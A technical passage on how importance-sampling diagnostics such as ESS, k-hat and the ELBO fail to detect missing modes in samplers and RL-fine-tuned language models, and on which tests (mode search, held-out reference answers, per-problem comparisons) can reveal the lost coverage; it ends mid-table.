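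### Equal weights with most of the target missing

For n samples with importance weights w₁ to wₙ, the ESS as a rate is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / [n (w₁² + … + wₙ²)].

Four equal weights give an ESS of 1. If one of the four is ten times as large as each of the others, the ESS is 0.41.

Xu proves that the ESS can be perfect however much of the target is missing. As before, let the policy copy the target within S and omit the rest, so that q(x) = p(x)/p(S). The numerator of each weight is Z p(x), so

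w(x) = Z p(x) / [p(x)/p(S)] = Z p(S).

This is the same for every sample, so the ESS is exactly 1 for any number of samples. But the missing mass is 1 − p(S), which can be as close to 1 as we like.

A trained policy won't copy the target this precisely, but the ESS stays high if the copy is close. Xu shows that if log q(x) is within δ of its value for an exact copy everywhere in S, the ESS is at least e^(−4δ). For errors of about 1%, this lower bound is 0.96, whether the policy misses a tenth of the target or nearly all of it.

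Xu tested this on a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. A sampler identical to one of the Gaussians missed 87.1% of the target's probability and had an ESS of 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996 in different runs. Normalizing flows trained by reverse KL covered two of the eight Gaussians and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, with an ESS between 0.907 and 0.965.

The comparison of samplers by Blessing and colleagues shows the ESS improving as coverage gets worse. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of 40 equally weighted Gaussians:

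| Dimensions | Mode coverage (0 to 1) | ESS | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.077 | −3.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.997 | −3.69 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.988 | −3.70 |

In two dimensions, the fitted Gaussian spread over several peaks, and many of its samples fell in the gaps between them, where the weights were low. In 50 dimensions, it fitted one peak almost perfectly. The ELBO of −3.69 is log(1/40), the expected value when log Z is 0 and the policy has kept one of 40 modes.

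One of the diffusion samplers, DDS, had a coverage score of about 0.99 in 50 dimensions, but its ESS was 0.003 and its ELBO was −13.3. These two scores are low partly because their calculation uses the whole path from noise to sample, which includes errors that don't affect the final samples. Even so, a user who chose between DDS and the Gaussian by ESS or ELBO would pick the Gaussian, which had lost 39 of the 40 modes.

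A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest ELBO may be selecting for mode collapse. In Blessing and colleagues' tests, narrow starting distributions limited samplers to a few modes and also tended to raise the ELBO. Training the starting distribution along with the rest of the sampler had the same effects.

### Wrong proportions do lower the ESS

The ESS does respond to weight misallocation. If a policy reaches every mode but in the wrong proportions, the weights differ from mode to mode. When it is accurate within each mode,

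ESS = 1 / Σ (p_j² / q_j), summed over all modes j.

Xu built samplers with known errors on the mixture of eight Gaussians and on the target with 32 modes. These are some of the results:

| Target | Support loss | Misallocation | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 modes | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 8 modes | 0 | 0.180 | 0.843 |
| 8 modes | 0 | 0.235 | 0.498 |
| 32 modes | 0 | 0.481 | 0.338 |
| 32 modes | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 |
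| 32 modes | 0 | 0.540 | 0.013 |

The sampler that misallocates 18% of the probability has an ESS of 0.843, which would satisfy most users. The last two rows show that a lower ESS doesn't always mean a larger loss. The sampler with an ESS of 0.144 gives all 32 modes the same probability. The one with an ESS of 0.013 puts too much probability on the target's heaviest modes, so the few samples it draws from the lighter ones have very large weights.

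This makes the ESS misleading when a mode fades gradually. Suppose a target has two equal modes, and the policy's share of the second mode shrinks during training. The ESS is 0.36 when that share is 10% and 0.04 when it is 1%. With unlimited samples, it would keep falling, to 0.000004 at a share of one in a million. But at that share, a batch of 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of containing nothing from the second mode, in which case the measured ESS is 1. A trainer would see the ESS fall and then recover, and could mistake the recovery for an improvement.

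If such a batch does include one sample from the second mode, that sample's weight is a million times each other sample's, and the ESS drops to 0.0001. These jumps may help explain why Blessing and colleagues found that the ESS was often close to either 0 or 1 on targets with several modes.

### A diagnostic for heavy tails

A few huge weights also make any reweighted average unreliable. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, propose a diagnostic called k-hat, which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. The calculation has three steps:

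1. Draw N samples from the policy and calculate their weights.
2. Keep the largest weights. The number to keep is N/5 or 3√N, whichever is smaller, so 10,000 samples give 300 weights.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family for extreme values, to these weights. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

For a positive k, the share of weights above a high threshold t falls roughly as t^(−1/k). Doubling t cuts that share to a quarter when k is 0.5 and to half when k is 1. The variance of the weights is infinite for k above 0.5, and their mean is also infinite for k above 1. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change k-hat, so the user can compute it without knowing Z.

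Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning when k exceeds 0.7, because they found that averages then converge too slowly to be useful. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) cites their result that the number of samples needed for a small error grows like exp(k/(1 − k)²). This factor is about 7 at k = 0.5, 2,400 at 0.7 and 500 million at 0.8.

Yao and colleagues used k-hat to test variational fits and found problems that other measures had not shown. In a linear regression with 100 predictors, the default rule stopped training once the ELBO was changing by less than 1%, and k-hat was 4.4. Training until the change was below 0.001% lowered k-hat to 0.61. In a logistic regression, they made the posterior harder to fit by increasing the correlation between predictors. Predictions on held-out data improved because correlated predictors make prediction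 easier, but k-hat rose as the variational fit worsened.

K-hat can also reveal a missing mode. Yao and colleagues fitted a cancer classifier with 7,129 features to only 72 observations. The Gaussian approximation missed one of two peaks in the distribution of some parameters, and k-hat was 9.8.

### When k-hat reads zero

Yao and colleagues also describe a failure that k-hat cannot detect. Their target is a mixture of two isolated peaks with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When a Gaussian matches only one peak, its importance weights are constant and k is 0, which indicates an excellent fit. They therefore call k-hat a local diagnostic.

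k-hat is exactly 0 only if no sample comes near the other peak. With peaks at 0 and 3 and a variance of 0.2, about two in 10,000 samples from the large peak land where the small peak contributes more to the target than the large one does, so a big batch could raise k-hat. If the small peak were at 6, only about one sample in 200 billion would land where the small peak contributes more.

Yao and colleagues reply that missing a mode in one parameter usually makes the overall fit poor enough for k-hat to detect, as in the cancer example. But the approximation in that example treated thousands of parameters as independent Gaussians, so it was likely to fit badly in many ways. A neural network that fits one mode closely, as Xu's flows did, may leave k-hat very little error to detect, so the reply is weakest for the most accurate samplers.

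### Estimating the forward KL by reweighting

Yao and colleagues suggest detecting the second peak with the forward KL, which they propose to estimate by reweighting the policy's samples. The ratio p(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/Z, so the estimate is

Σ (wᵢ / total weight) × log (wᵢ / Z), summed over the samples.

When Z is unknown, the user has to estimate it, and the obvious choice is the mean of the same weights. For a policy on the large peak, every weight is 0.8 Z, so the mean is also 0.8 Z. Each weight divided by this estimate is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the estimated forward KL is 0. The true value for the Gaussian on the large peak is 4.0.

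The problem arises with other targets too. With the mean weight in place of Z, the formula equals log n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, so, like the ESS, it measures how even the weights are. It can't exceed log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples, even when the true forward KL is infinite.

If Z were known, the estimate would be log 0.8, or −0.22. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this would show that something was missing. But a user who knew Z could also compare Z directly with the mean weight and see that a fifth of the total was missing.

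### High readings are hard to interpret too

The opposite problem arises in high dimensions, where k-hat can be high even when no mode is missing. Yao and colleagues note that variational fits tend to move further from the true joint distribution as the number of dimensions grows, which raises k. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) describes finite-variance weights that are indistinguishable from infinite-variance weights in realistic samples, so k-hat can be high even when the variance is finite. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* extends the warning to weights with a very large upper limit. A reading above 0.7 can therefore come from many small errors across the parameters.

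Checking one parameter at a time can still miss a poor approximation. In a model of test-coaching effects in eight schools, Yao and colleagues found a k-hat of 1.00 for all the parameters together, but misleadingly small values for the individual school effects, whose distributions were too wide in the approximation.

Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, tested k-hat on real data from 157 supernovae. They fitted 28 parameters to each supernova's changing brightness and compared the estimated distances with those from a conventional simulation. The differences in distance did not appear to correlate with k-hat, and they concluded that k-hat was not effective for judging their fits, at least for distance. K-hat could still have been right about the joint fit, because 24 of the 28 parameters describe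 leftover variation in each supernova's light, and a poor joint fit may not mean a poor distance estimate.

### What fine-tuning measures miss

Average reward, pass@1 and human ratings, the usual measures for language models, detect even less than the ESS does. They score one answer at a time, so they don't detect support loss or misallocation among equally good answers.

The next table applies several measures to policies from Dymetman's five-output example, where the reference model passes the check half the time. The last row covers a harder problem. ESS and missing mass are relative to the filtered model for each problem.

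| Policy | Pass@1 | ESS | KL to the reference | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Single-answer | 100% | 1 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.21 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Filtered model, if the reference passes 10% of the time | 100% | 1 | 2.30 | 0 |

Ratings can even favor a collapsed policy. If raters slightly prefer one of several acceptable answers, a policy that always gives that answer will score higher than the filtered model. Comparing one answer from each of two models has the same weakness, because raters can't see repetition, such as that of the coffee jokes, in a single answer.

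Pass@k registers a loss only when the policy rarely gives any correct answer, so the single-answer policy passes at every k.

At β = 0.001, the full training objective differs by only 0.0016 between the filtered model and the single-answer policy, as calculated earlier. If a model passes 99% of the time, the average reward over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.003, so random variation would hide the difference.

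Of these measures, the KL to the reference separates the two policies most clearly. The policy's own samples are enough to do this because the reference model's probabilities sum to one, so there is no unknown normalizing constant Z. As the policy concentrates on fewer answers, its probabilities for them rise while the reference model's stay the same.

But the KL also rises for reasons that have nothing to do with losing answers:

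- **Difficulty.** The KL of an always-correct policy includes the log(1/A) term from earlier, which grows as the reference model's pass rate A falls. The last row of the table has the same KL as the single-answer policy, although it has lost nothing.
- **Wording.** If the reference model uses two wordings of each answer equally often and the policy always picks one, the KL rises by 0.69 nats, even if every distinct answer keeps its share.
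- **Length.** The KL for a whole response adds up over its tokens. A small change in style that contributes 0.01 nats per token adds 5 nats to a 500-token response, about three times the gap between the single-answer policy and the filtered model.

A trainer can correct the policy's reverse KL to the reference model for difficulty by measuring the reference model's pass rate, A, on each problem and subtracting log(1/A). If the policy is always correct, the remainder is its reverse KL to the reference model filtered to correct answers, which still combines lost answers with changes in wording and style.

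## What can reveal a missing region

A policy's own samples can't show that it has missed a region, so a test must use information from another source. Some tests need only a second training run, while others need samples from the target.

### More runs and simulated data

A second run from a different starting point can expose a loss in the first. Suppose two runs on Yao and colleagues' two-peak target end on different peaks. The mean importance weight is 0.8 Z for the run on the large peak and 0.2 Z for the other. The user doesn't know Z, but the two sets of samples don't overlap, so Z must be at least the sum of the two means. The run on the large peak therefore misses at least 20% of the target, and the other misses at least 80%. (This argument follows from the definition of the weights and is not a published diagnostic.)

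Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the runs can share a bias. In Soletskyi and colleagues' two-Gaussian theory, almost every random start leads to the heavier peak when the number of dimensions is very large.

Bayesian statisticians can also simulate data for which they know the right answer. Yao and colleagues propose a test of this kind, variational simulation-based calibration:

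1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Fit the policy to that dataset.
3. Record how much of the policy's probability lies below the true value.
4. Repeat for many datasets and plot the results as a histogram.

The true value is an exact sample from the posterior for its dataset, so perfect fits give a flat histogram. Yao and colleagues consider flatness too strict a requirement and test only whether the histogram is symmetric around 0.5. Asymmetry shows that the fits are biased.

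The symmetry test can miss a lost peak. Suppose every posterior has two equal, distant peaks. If every fit keeps the right-hand peak, the true value lies to the left of all the policy's probability half the time, so half of the recorded values are 0 and the test detects the asymmetry. If each fit keeps one of the peaks at random, a quarter of the values are 0 and a quarter are 1, so the histogram is symmetric, though far from flat.

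Yao and colleagues also warn that the test averages over simulated datasets, so a method that passes can still fail on the real dataset. The test needs a model that generates data from parameters, which a magnet's energy function or a language model's reward doesn't provide.

### Comparing normalizing constants

An independent estimate of Z gives a more direct test of one policy. Xu proves that

average over q of w(x) = Z × (1 − support loss).

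As with the q-estimator in φ⁴ theory, the mean weight includes only the regions that the policy reaches. The support loss is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the mean weight to Z.

The formula estimates a quantity that does not depend on weight misallocation, so more computation would not help it detect that error. Xu checked this on samplers with known errors. Three of them omitted modes holding 0.1038 of an eight-Gaussian target, and their misallocation ranged from 0 to 0.059. With the exact Z, the formula gave 0.1038, 0.1041 and 0.1043. Twelve other samplers reached every mode but misallocated up to 0.637 of the probability, and the formula stayed within 0.037 of zero for all of them. The ESS can detect misallocation but not missing modes, so a user who knows Z can detect both kinds of error by using the two together.

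Z is usually unknown, and estimating it well enough takes a lot of computation. Detecting a 10% loss requires an error in log Z smaller than about 0.1. Xu estimated Z with a carefully tuned sequential Monte Carlo method. For the three samplers that omitted modes, this method estimated losses of 0.058 to 0.064, little more than half the true value. A simpler method was off by 4.1 in log Z and never detected a loss. These errors tend to hide losses, because a method that has not explored the whole target underestimates Z, which makes the policy look complete.

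### Searching for the modes

Xu's own check uses the energy function to look for modes and then tests whether the policy visits them, without using Z. Finding one point in a missing mode should be much easier than learning to sample the whole mode.

1. **Restarts.** An optimizer starts from many scattered points and follows the energy down to a minimum. A final stage uses second derivatives to locate the minimum precisely. Without this stage, on one target, points from the same mode ended up about 18 units apart and looked like separate modes.
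2. **Local masses.** At each minimum x_j, the check fits a Gaussian with the same height and curvature as exp(−E). The total under it is m_j = exp(−E(x_j)) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det A_j, where d is the number of dimensions and A_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. Dividing each m_j by their sum gives an estimate of p_j.
3. **Coverage.** The check draws samples from the policy and assigns each to the nearest minimum, with distances scaled by the local curvature. The shares are estimates of q_j.
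4. **Missing mass.** It adds up the shortfalls, max(p_j − q_j, 0).

In the two-peak example, the peaks have the same curvature and one is four times as high as the other, so their estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If all the policy's samples are at the higher peak, the estimated missing mass is 0.2.

Real modes are rarely Gaussian, but an error that multiplies every local mass by the same factor cancels when we divide by the sum. If the factors differ from a common value by at most a fraction η, the estimate of M is off by at most 2η/(1 − η).

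Xu compared the check with the best sequential Monte Carlo estimate on three 16-dimensional targets. Each method's budget is given as a share of the sampler's training budget, and its error is the average error in its estimate of the missing mass.

| Target | Mode search: cost | Error | Sequential Monte Carlo: cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gaussians, 256 restarts | 2.7% | 0.0183 | 70.5% | 0.0154 |
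| 8 Gaussians, 1,024 restarts | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.0154 |
| 32 modes | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 281.7% | 0.0080 |
| 32 modes, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 281.7% | 0.1108 |

The check takes longer in higher dimensions because of the second derivatives. On the 32-mode target, it rose from 2.7% of training time in 16 dimensions to 18.7% in 128. Xu extrapolates that the check would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

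The check needs samples from the policy but not the probabilities q(x), so it also works for diffusion samplers whose ESS can't be calculated. It estimated the missing mass to within 0.006 both for the sampler that had reached only one of 32 modes and for the one that had reached all 32 in the wrong proportions. Comparing normalizing constants would not have revealed the second sampler's error, even with q(x) available.

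Conventional simulation can also reveal a missing region, but it takes more computation. Parallel tempering runs copies of a simulation at several temperatures and swaps their states, which helps them cross between modes. On the 32-mode target, its estimate of the missing mass matched the true value, using about 16 times as much computation as the mode search.

### When the search itself is incomplete

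The estimate covers only the modes the search finds. If a target has two equal modes and the search finds only the one the policy covers, the estimated missing mass is 0 instead of 0.5. An incomplete search can also exaggerate a loss, because the check divides the local masses by a total that is too small.

To detect an incomplete search, Xu compares the results of all the restarts with those of a quarter of them. An estimate passes if the total mass and the number of modes are each less than 10% higher with all the restarts, and if modes that only one restart found hold less than 5% of the mass. These thresholds are rules of thumb.

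Xu tested this self-check on all 60 combinations of the three targets, four search budgets and five random seeds. It accepted 16 estimates, of which 15 were within 0.01 of the truth. With 1,024 restarts it accepted 13 out of 15, and the average error was at most 0.0014 on every target. It also rejected many good estimates, which leads only to some additional searching. On the rotated target, for example, it rejected all five estimates at 256 restarts, although their average error was 0.0008.

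Wrongly accepting an estimate is more worrying. A mode that no restart reaches affects neither the total mass nor the count, so the search looks complete without it. If each restart has a 0.1% chance of reaching a mode, 1,024 restarts will all miss it 36% of the time. The chance of reaching a mode depends on the size of the area that leads downhill to it, and a mode that is hard to reach can still hold most of the target's probability.

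Small estimates also need caution, because estimation error alone can produce them. For a perfect sampler on the eight-Gaussian target, the check gave a missing mass of 0.098 with 256 restarts and 0.006 with 1,024. Errors in the individual p_j and q_j don't cancel, because the formula counts every shortfall and ignores every excess.

Xu found the check's limits by testing it on a cluster of 13 atoms that attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. The cluster's energy has roughly 1,500 local minima. Five searches of 6,000 restarts all found the lowest one, but each found only 413 to 446 minima in total. Moving or rotating the whole cluster leaves its energy unchanged, which makes det A_j zero and the local mass undefined. A standard correction from chemical physics fixed that problem, but not the incomplete search.

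At a temperature of 1/8 in the model's units, the lowest minimum holds essentially all the probability, so there is no other mode to lose. At 1/5, several minima share the probability, and 500 restarts captured on average 63% of what 6,000 restarts found, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. At 1/3 and above, they captured less than 4%. Xu therefore found no temperature at which the check was both reliable and needed. In hot clusters, the minima with the most probability tend to be broad and shallow, and the optimizer rarely ends up in them.

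The search also requires an energy with derivatives, so it can't be used on a magnet's up-or-down spins or on text.

### Tests that use target samples

Samples from the target make a search for modes unnecessary. Blessing and colleagues use them to calculate an evidence upper bound, or EUBO:

EUBO = average over p of log w(x) = log Z + KL(p‖q).

The ELBO is log Z minus the reverse KL, and the EUBO is log Z plus the forward KL, so log Z lies between them. Subtracting the ELBO from the EUBO cancels log Z and leaves the sum of the two KLs, which is zero only when the policy matches the target distribution exactly.

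For the two-atom magnet, the ELBO favors Policy A, which has lost "both down". The EUBO is 4.29 for A and 3.31 for B. Lower is better for an upper bound, so the EUBO favors B.

The forward ESS is Z divided by the average of w(x) over target samples. With unlimited samples, it equals the ordinary ESS. Both are 0.04 for Policy A, but estimating the ordinary ESS accurately takes far more samples. Small batches from Policy A often contain no "both down", which makes the ordinary ESS estimate too high. Ten samples from the target include at least one "both down" 99.9% of the time, and its large weight lowers the forward ESS estimate.

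Entropic mode coverage, the score from 0 to 1 in Blessing and colleagues' comparison, needs the locations of the modes but no target samples. For K modes, it is the entropy of the policy's shares q_j divided by log K. The score can be misleading when the modes should have unequal shares. On Noble and colleagues' target with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a correct sampler scores 0.92, while one that splits its samples evenly scores 1. Blessing and colleagues suggest a different score for such targets.

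Target samples were available for only five of the 12 targets, and mode locations for four. Users will usually have neither for a new problem.

### Scoring held-out answers from the reference model

Language models with pass/fail rewards are an exception, because the reference model's correct answers are exact samples from the filtered model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* points out that the normalizing constant is the reference model's pass rate A, which we can estimate from the same draws. We can therefore adapt the tests for physics samplers. We derived the formulas in this part from these two facts, and they are not established diagnostics.

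To compare normalizing constants, we average π_ref(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples, counting wrong answers as zero. This average estimates A × (1 − support loss). In Dymetman's five-output example, A is 0.5. The average for the single-answer policy is 0.10, so its support loss is 0.80. The average for the lopsided policy is 0.5, which correctly indicates no support loss but doesn't reveal that the policy misallocates probability.

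Scoring the reference model's correct answers under the fine-tuned policy detects both. It gives an estimate of the forward KL from the filtered model:

KL(filtered‖π) = average over accepted answers of log [π_ref(y)/π(y)] + log(1/A).

This value also rises when the policy makes mistakes. If μ is the policy's pass rate, subtracting log(1/μ) leaves the divergence among correct answers only:

D = average over accepted answers of log [π_ref(y)/π(y)] + log(μ/A).

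If fine-tuning has only filtered out mistakes, every correct answer has become more likely by the same factor, μ/A, and D is zero. In the last row of the next table, the collapsed policy gives each of the other two valid outputs a probability of one in a million.

| Policy | Forward KL from the filtered model | D |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model plus 7% invalid outputs | 0.07 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.69 | 0 |
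| Lopsided | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Nearly single-answer | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The same scores also give the missing mass among correct answers. It is the average, over accepted answers, of

max(0, 1 − (A/μ) × π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a thousand accepted answers give a standard error of at most 0.016, not counting errors in A and μ.

The accepted answers must not have been in the training data, because a policy could look broad on answers it has memorized and still have lost others. Some methods train on this kind of sample.

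If a fraction A of answers pass, collecting a thousand accepted answers takes 1,000/A draws on average, which is 10,000 draws at a pass rate of 10% and a million at 0.1%. Scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating one, because the model can process all its tokens at once.

Long answers are a more serious problem because these formulas treat every text as its own region, so a change in style looks like a loss. Merging regions can only lower M, so the text-level estimate is an upper limit on the loss of distinct behaviors, and for long answers that limit may be close to 1. Comparing groups of answers helps. If solutions by one method have become 12 nats less likely and solutions by another only 2, a change of style common to both can't explain the 10-nat difference. A researcher can also list the methods in the accepted answers and count how often each appears in the policy's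 samples.

### Where reference samples are not enough

Graded rewards break the method when β is small, because a few rare answers can then dominate the fine-tuning target. Suppose nearly all of the reference model's answers earn 0.9 and one in a million earns 1.0. At β = 0.001, the target weights the reference probability of the better answers about 10^43 times as heavily, so they make up almost all of the target. A batch of 10,000 draws from the reference model has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Such a batch looks like a reliable sample because its answers have equal weights, but the target gives those answers almost no probability.

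More generally, if the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ESS of the reweighted samples is exp(−σ²/β²) of the number drawn. This is 37% when β equals σ and about 0.01% when β is a third of σ. A researcher could instead treat every answer above a chosen reward threshold as acceptable. The tests then work as before, but they measure losses relative to the reference model restricted to those answers, not relative to the training target.

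The reference model also can't supply answers it never gives. A researcher needs to get those from a solver, another model or human writers.

### Published tests on language models

The closest published version of held-out scoring uses a solver to list every valid solution. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, and between steps 50 and 275 its pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%. Meanwhile, the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples per problem fell from 34% to 11%. That share also fell, from 56% to 29%, on the 58 problems that the model solved at both points.

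Zhou and Li then compared the log-probabilities that an early and a late version of the model assigned to 1,530 solver-written solutions. Log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operator and by only 0.28 after it. Unfamiliar wording in the solver's text could explain part of the drop, but the largest fall was on the first number, which determines how the solution begins. The average does not estimate the forward KL from the filtered model, because the solver's solutions do not follow the reference model's probabilities.

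Zhou and Li also found that the model at step 275 could still complete solutions it no longer started. In 28 cases, the model had used a particular opening, such as "4 ×", at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the later model completed a valid solution from it 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier one.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) applies scoring to ordinary mathematics problems and reports that the base model's own solutions became less likely during reinforcement learning, whether they were correct or not. This fall is desirable for wrong solutions. For correct ones, it is the opposite of what the pass/fail target requires, since that target makes every correct answer more likely. Some of the fall may come from changes in wording.

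Other researchers score in the opposite direction, measuring how likely the trained model's answers are under the base model. Yue and colleagues found that these answers were already likely. On one theorem in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times, and the proof also had a high probability under the base model. This comparison can show whether training added new behavior, but it cannot detect a loss, because a policy that repeats one common answer still scores well.

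For problems that a model rarely solves, Wu and colleagues took reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) before and after reinforcement learning. On 2024 AIME questions that only the base model had solved, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12, or by 0.22 nats per token. On olympiad questions that only the trained model had solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. But it also rose from 8.76 to 14.91 on AIME questions that neither model had solved, so a rise in perplexity alone does not identify a lost solution.

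Human-written answers could serve the same purpose for requests without an automatic check. Annotators would write several acceptable answers to each prompt, and researchers would compare how much fine-tuning had changed the probability of each. An answer whose probability had fallen much further than the others' might belong to a lost behavior. A low probability both before and after fine-tuning would mean little, because people word things differently from language models. Researchers could also give the policy the opening words of a suspect answer, as Zhou and Li did, to see whether it could still finish the answer.

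### Comparing solved problems one by one

Researchers can also look for whole problems that a policy no longer solves. Wu and colleagues sampled up to thousands of answers per question from models before and after reinforcement learning and compared the results question by question. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model still solved 2,388 questions, solved 48 new ones and no longer solved 175. Two runs of the same model would also disagree on questions it rarely solves, but the gains and losses would be about equal, so a split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be chance.

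Overall pass@k can stay the same even when the set of solved questions changes. On one language benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 12 of 50 questions both before and after training, but only ten were the same questions. Chance could explain a change this small, with two questions gained and two lost. Comparing which questions are solved also can't detect a lost method if the policy still solves the question another way.

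### How many samples a test needs

If a policy shows a behavior with probability ε, n samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), or about 3/ε.

| Probability of the behavior | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Seeing every one of 100 such behaviors takes more samples, up to about 7.6/ε.

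By the same formula, a failed search only puts an upper bound on the success rate, which may still be above zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, the success rate is below 0.037% with 95% confidence.

In ten of its 59 correct answers to a word problem about baking cookies, a base model studied by Zhou and Li worked backward from the final number. Its reinforcement-trained version never did so in 64 attempts. If the trained model still used the method 17% of the time, the chance of this would be less than one in 100,000, so the method has become rarer. But 64 attempts without it show only that its rate is probably below 4.6%. Telling whether it has practically disappeared would take many more samples.

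Support loss defined by a relative threshold takes more samples to establish. If the filtered model produces a behavior 1% of the time, showing that the policy's rate is below a hundredth of that takes about 30,000 samples with no occurrences. Scoring a particular answer doesn't require this sampling, because a language model can calculate a probability of one in a trillion as easily as one in ten.

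### Why no finite search can rule out a missing region

Xu proves that no number of energy calculations can certify that a policy has missed nothing. For any algorithm that estimates the missing mass after evaluating the energy function and its derivatives at N points, Xu constructs a second target on which the algorithm must give the same answer.

1. Run the algorithm on the original target and record the N points.
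2. Choose a location far from all of them.
3. Add a narrow Gaussian bump there, large enough to hold nearly all of the new target's probability.
4. The bump falls off so quickly that it changes exp(−E) and its derivatives at the N points by less than the computer's precision.

The algorithm receives the same numbers for both targets, so it returns the same estimate. But a policy that covers the original target perfectly misses almost all of the new one.

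In many dimensions, there is plenty of room for such a bump. With 16 dimensions, a million evaluations, an original Z of 1 and a precision of 10^−16, Xu's formula implies that a bump holding 99% of the probability can go undetected if it is about 10.3 units from every evaluated point. A million balls of that radius can't fill a ball of radius 25, so there is always a place for the bump inside the larger ball. Additional knowledge about the target could rule out such a bump. For example, a physicist may know that the energy changes too slowly to produce one, or that symmetry determines where every mode must be.

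The proof also doesn't apply to methods that use exact samples from the target, because it covers only algorithms that evaluate the energy and its derivatives. Suppose 3,000 accepted answers from a reference model all use methods that also appear in the fine-tuned policy's samples. Then, with 95% confidence, the methods the policy has dropped make up less than about 0.1% of the answers the reference model gives that pass the check. Drawing more accepted answers lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. The limit also doesn't cover good answers that the check rejects.

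## Whether wider coverage is worth its cost

A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths runs into it. This problem arises in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy demonstrations from an expert who may sometimes go left and sometimes right. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that copying one of the expert's options is often enough, and they favor reverse KL because it drops the other options.

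Suppose the expert steers to about −1 half the time and about +1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each, and that any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The policy is a single Gaussian.

| Policy | Objective | Chance of hitting the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Width fixed at 0.2 | Forward KL | 99% |
| Adjustable width | Forward KL | 38% |
| Either | Reverse KL | 0.6% |

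The expert's rate is also 0.6%. The reverse-KL policy has lost half of the expert's behavior but drives as safely as the expert.

Ke and colleagues give a starker example with three actions. The expert takes actions a and b equally often and never takes c. The learner must choose between always taking a, always taking b, and a mixed policy that takes a and b with a small probability each, say 5%, and c otherwise. The mixed policy has a forward KL of 2.3, while the other two have an infinite forward KL. Minimizing forward KL therefore selects the mixed policy, even though it takes c 90% of the time. Their tests on larger simulated robots are weaker evidence for the argument, because the demonstrations had only one mode.

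*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that many prefer reverse KL because the alternative can produce dangerous behavior, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cites Ke and colleagues as one reason for using reverse KL. *f-GAIL* (2020) argues that the right divergence depends on the task, and its method learns one from the demonstrations.

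The case for mode-seeking depends on the policy being unable to represent both ways around the obstacle. A mixture of two Gaussians could go left half the time and right half the time, and it would hit the obstacle no more often than the expert. Ke and colleagues also suggest using a loss that covers the demonstrations and adding a separate penalty for hitting obstacles, since trainers often know what the expert avoids.

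### When a check can remove the mistakes

The same choice arises with Dymetman's bigram model. A wide policy fitted by forward KL produces valid output only about 39% of the time, while a narrow one fitted by reverse KL nearly always does. The narrow policy is better for someone who has to use the first output unchecked.

The comparison changes if the user can check sequences and discard the invalid ones. The wide policy then needs about 2.6 attempts per valid sequence. Dymetman gives its forward KL from the filtered model as about 1.02, and discarding the invalid sequences lowers this by log(1/0.39), or 0.94, to about 0.08. Pinsker's inequality limits the missing mass to the square root of half the KL, so the wide policy's missing mass after discarding is at most about 0.2. The narrow policy's missing mass stays at about 0.67 because it produces hardly any invalid sequences to discard.

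In this example, wider coverage lowers accuracy only if nobody checks the outputs before using them. It is therefore riskier for a robot, which can't undo a crash, than for a mathematician, who can discard a failed proof.

### Rewarding correct answers that have become rare

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* trains toward the filtered model with α-divergences, a family that approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. The policy π generates answers, and each answer y earns

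min[(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10],

where p is the filtered model. The method then subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. The formula gives these rewards before the subtraction:

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
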